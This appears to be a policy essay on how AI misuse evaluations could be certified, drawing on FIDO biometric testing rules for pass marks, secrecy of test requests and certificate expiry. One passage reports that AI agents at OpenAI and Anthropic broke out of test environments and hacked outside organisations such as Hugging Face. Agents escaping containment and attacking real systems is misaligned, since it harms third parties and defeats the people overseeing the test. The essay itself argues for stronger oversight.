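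The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

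The auditors may not measure how much a model helps criminals. The White House statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check that without measuring help to criminals. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an audit would show only that the company follows them.

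Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. FIDO answers it by accrediting laboratories, examining their testers and approving their test plans.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the Commission would still have to choose tasks, a baseline and a limit before it could judge a model's misuse uplift.

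The first formal investigations may concern accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the European Commission was still assessing both companies' answers to its questions and might open proceedings in December or January. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers incidents during tests.

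These escapes suggest that, to be accredited, misuse evaluators should also have to show that an agent can't attack real computers from inside the test. FIDO makes laboratories lock up their materials and restrict who may enter the test area, even though a stolen gelatin finger would endanger only the person whose fingerprint it copies.

### Who sets the pass mark?

An early draft of FIDO's requirements allowed most kinds of fake to succeed up to 20 per cent of the time. The FIDO Alliance set the limit at 7 per cent in 2020, then added an easier level at 15 per cent in 2021. No experiment can determine the right limit, because it depends on how much security buyers need and how many wrongly rejected owners they will tolerate. Vendors help choose it, since some editors of the requirements work for companies that sell biometric products.

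People who buy a fingerprint reader bear much of the risk if it is weak, and they can choose one tested to a stricter level, but the victims of a biological attack wouldn't have chosen the AI model that helped the attacker. A developer also loses sales if its model fails the test, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient pass mark. For the most serious harms, a public body should therefore set the pass mark. Developers could still supply evidence, since they know their models best.

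That body would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose it sets the limit for uplift at 5 percentage points. Under one possible rule, a model fails only if a trial shows that its uplift is above the limit. Under another, a model passes only if the trial shows that its uplift is below the limit. The Active Site trial couldn't rule out a gain of 7 points on its central tasks, so its models would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

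The first rule rewards developers for running small trials, because a small trial rarely proves anything, while the second gives them a reason to pay for larger ones. The second rule would be expensive, but it seems the better choice where a single successful attack could kill many people. The first may be good enough for common frauds, where a mistake does less harm and evaluators can correct it later.

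### How much should testers publish?

A spoof laboratory can describe its recipe for gelatin fingerprints to the vendor without much danger. But a misuse evaluator may have a working software attack, a way around a model's safeguards or a detailed question about a virus. Publishing these could help attackers. It could also let developers train their models to refuse the exact requests in the test.

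FIDO's policy includes a useful precedent for handling the second problem. If a vendor changes the matching software in a certified component but keeps the sensor, the laboratory can retest it with samples it collected earlier, provided the vendor hasn't received them. Misuse evaluators could likewise show the developer half of their harmful requests and keep the other half secret. If an updated model's safeguards let through 2 per cent of the requests the developer had seen and 15 per cent of the others, the developer has probably trained the safeguards to block those particular requests without fixing the underlying weakness.

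Keeping requests secret is harder when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer may be able to read the requests. FIDO deals with a similar problem in software-only products by requiring the vendor to supply a separate copy, which the laboratory alone controls during the test. AI developers might resist handing over a copy of a frontier model, since it could be stolen from the evaluator. A compromise would be to run the test on the developer's computers, but with logs that only the evaluator can open.

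Keeping evidence secret from the public also limits outside review. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could assess only what Anthropic had published. They suggested that an outside assessor see all the confidential evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. Readers would have to trust the assessor, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer alone.

The number of successes in each group, the participants' experience and the date of the baseline are nearly always safe enough to publish. The evaluator should have the right to publish these details even if the developer objects. Otherwise developers could release their good results and withhold the bad ones, as vendors can under FIDO's rules.

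### When does a result expire?

The FIDO Alliance's certificates for remote face checks last three years, and vendors have another six months to complete a new test. The policy lists no expiry date for certificates on components such as fingerprint readers. When the Alliance updates its requirements, it normally stops certifying products under the old version after six months. In an emergency it can stop immediately, but products already certified under the old version don't automatically lose their certificates.

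Many results would be out of date long before a three-year certificate expired. If Anthropic kept up its recent pace of ten weeks between Mythos models, it would release about 15 more in that time. An expiry date would still be useful, because developers often keep older models available.

FIDO also requires action when a product changes. The vendor of a remote face check has to report a significant software update or a newly found vulnerability. The secretariat then decides whether the change is harmless, needs a limited retest or requires a new certificate. A similar scheme for misuse evaluations, which is only a proposal, might look like this:

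| What changes | What goes out of date | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | All results for the model | The whole evaluation |
| The classifiers | Results with safeguards on | The tests of the safeguards |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak | The let-through rate | An urgent test with that jailbreak |
| The model gets new tools, such as internet access | Completion rates | Tasks in which the tools could help |
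| A better open-weight model appears | The baseline | A trial with new people in both groups |

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, for example, any earlier let-through rate for biology would have become outdated immediately, while a trial of the same model without safeguards would have remained valid. Evaluators could have repeated the cheap automated tests within days and kept the results of an expensive laboratory trial.

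FIDO's procedure for suspending a certificate would be too slow for some of these changes. The secretariat gives a vendor at least 30 days' notice, and it removes the product from the public list without announcing the suspension. If someone publishes a jailbreak that makes a model help with serious attacks, thousands of people could use the jailbreak within a day. The certifier would need to be able to suspend a pass immediately and announce the suspension publicly.

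Suspension would work for a model on the developer's own computers, because the developer can restore the safeguards or switch off access. It wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. An open-weight model would therefore need a wider margin before release, to allow for better tools and methods that attackers may have later.
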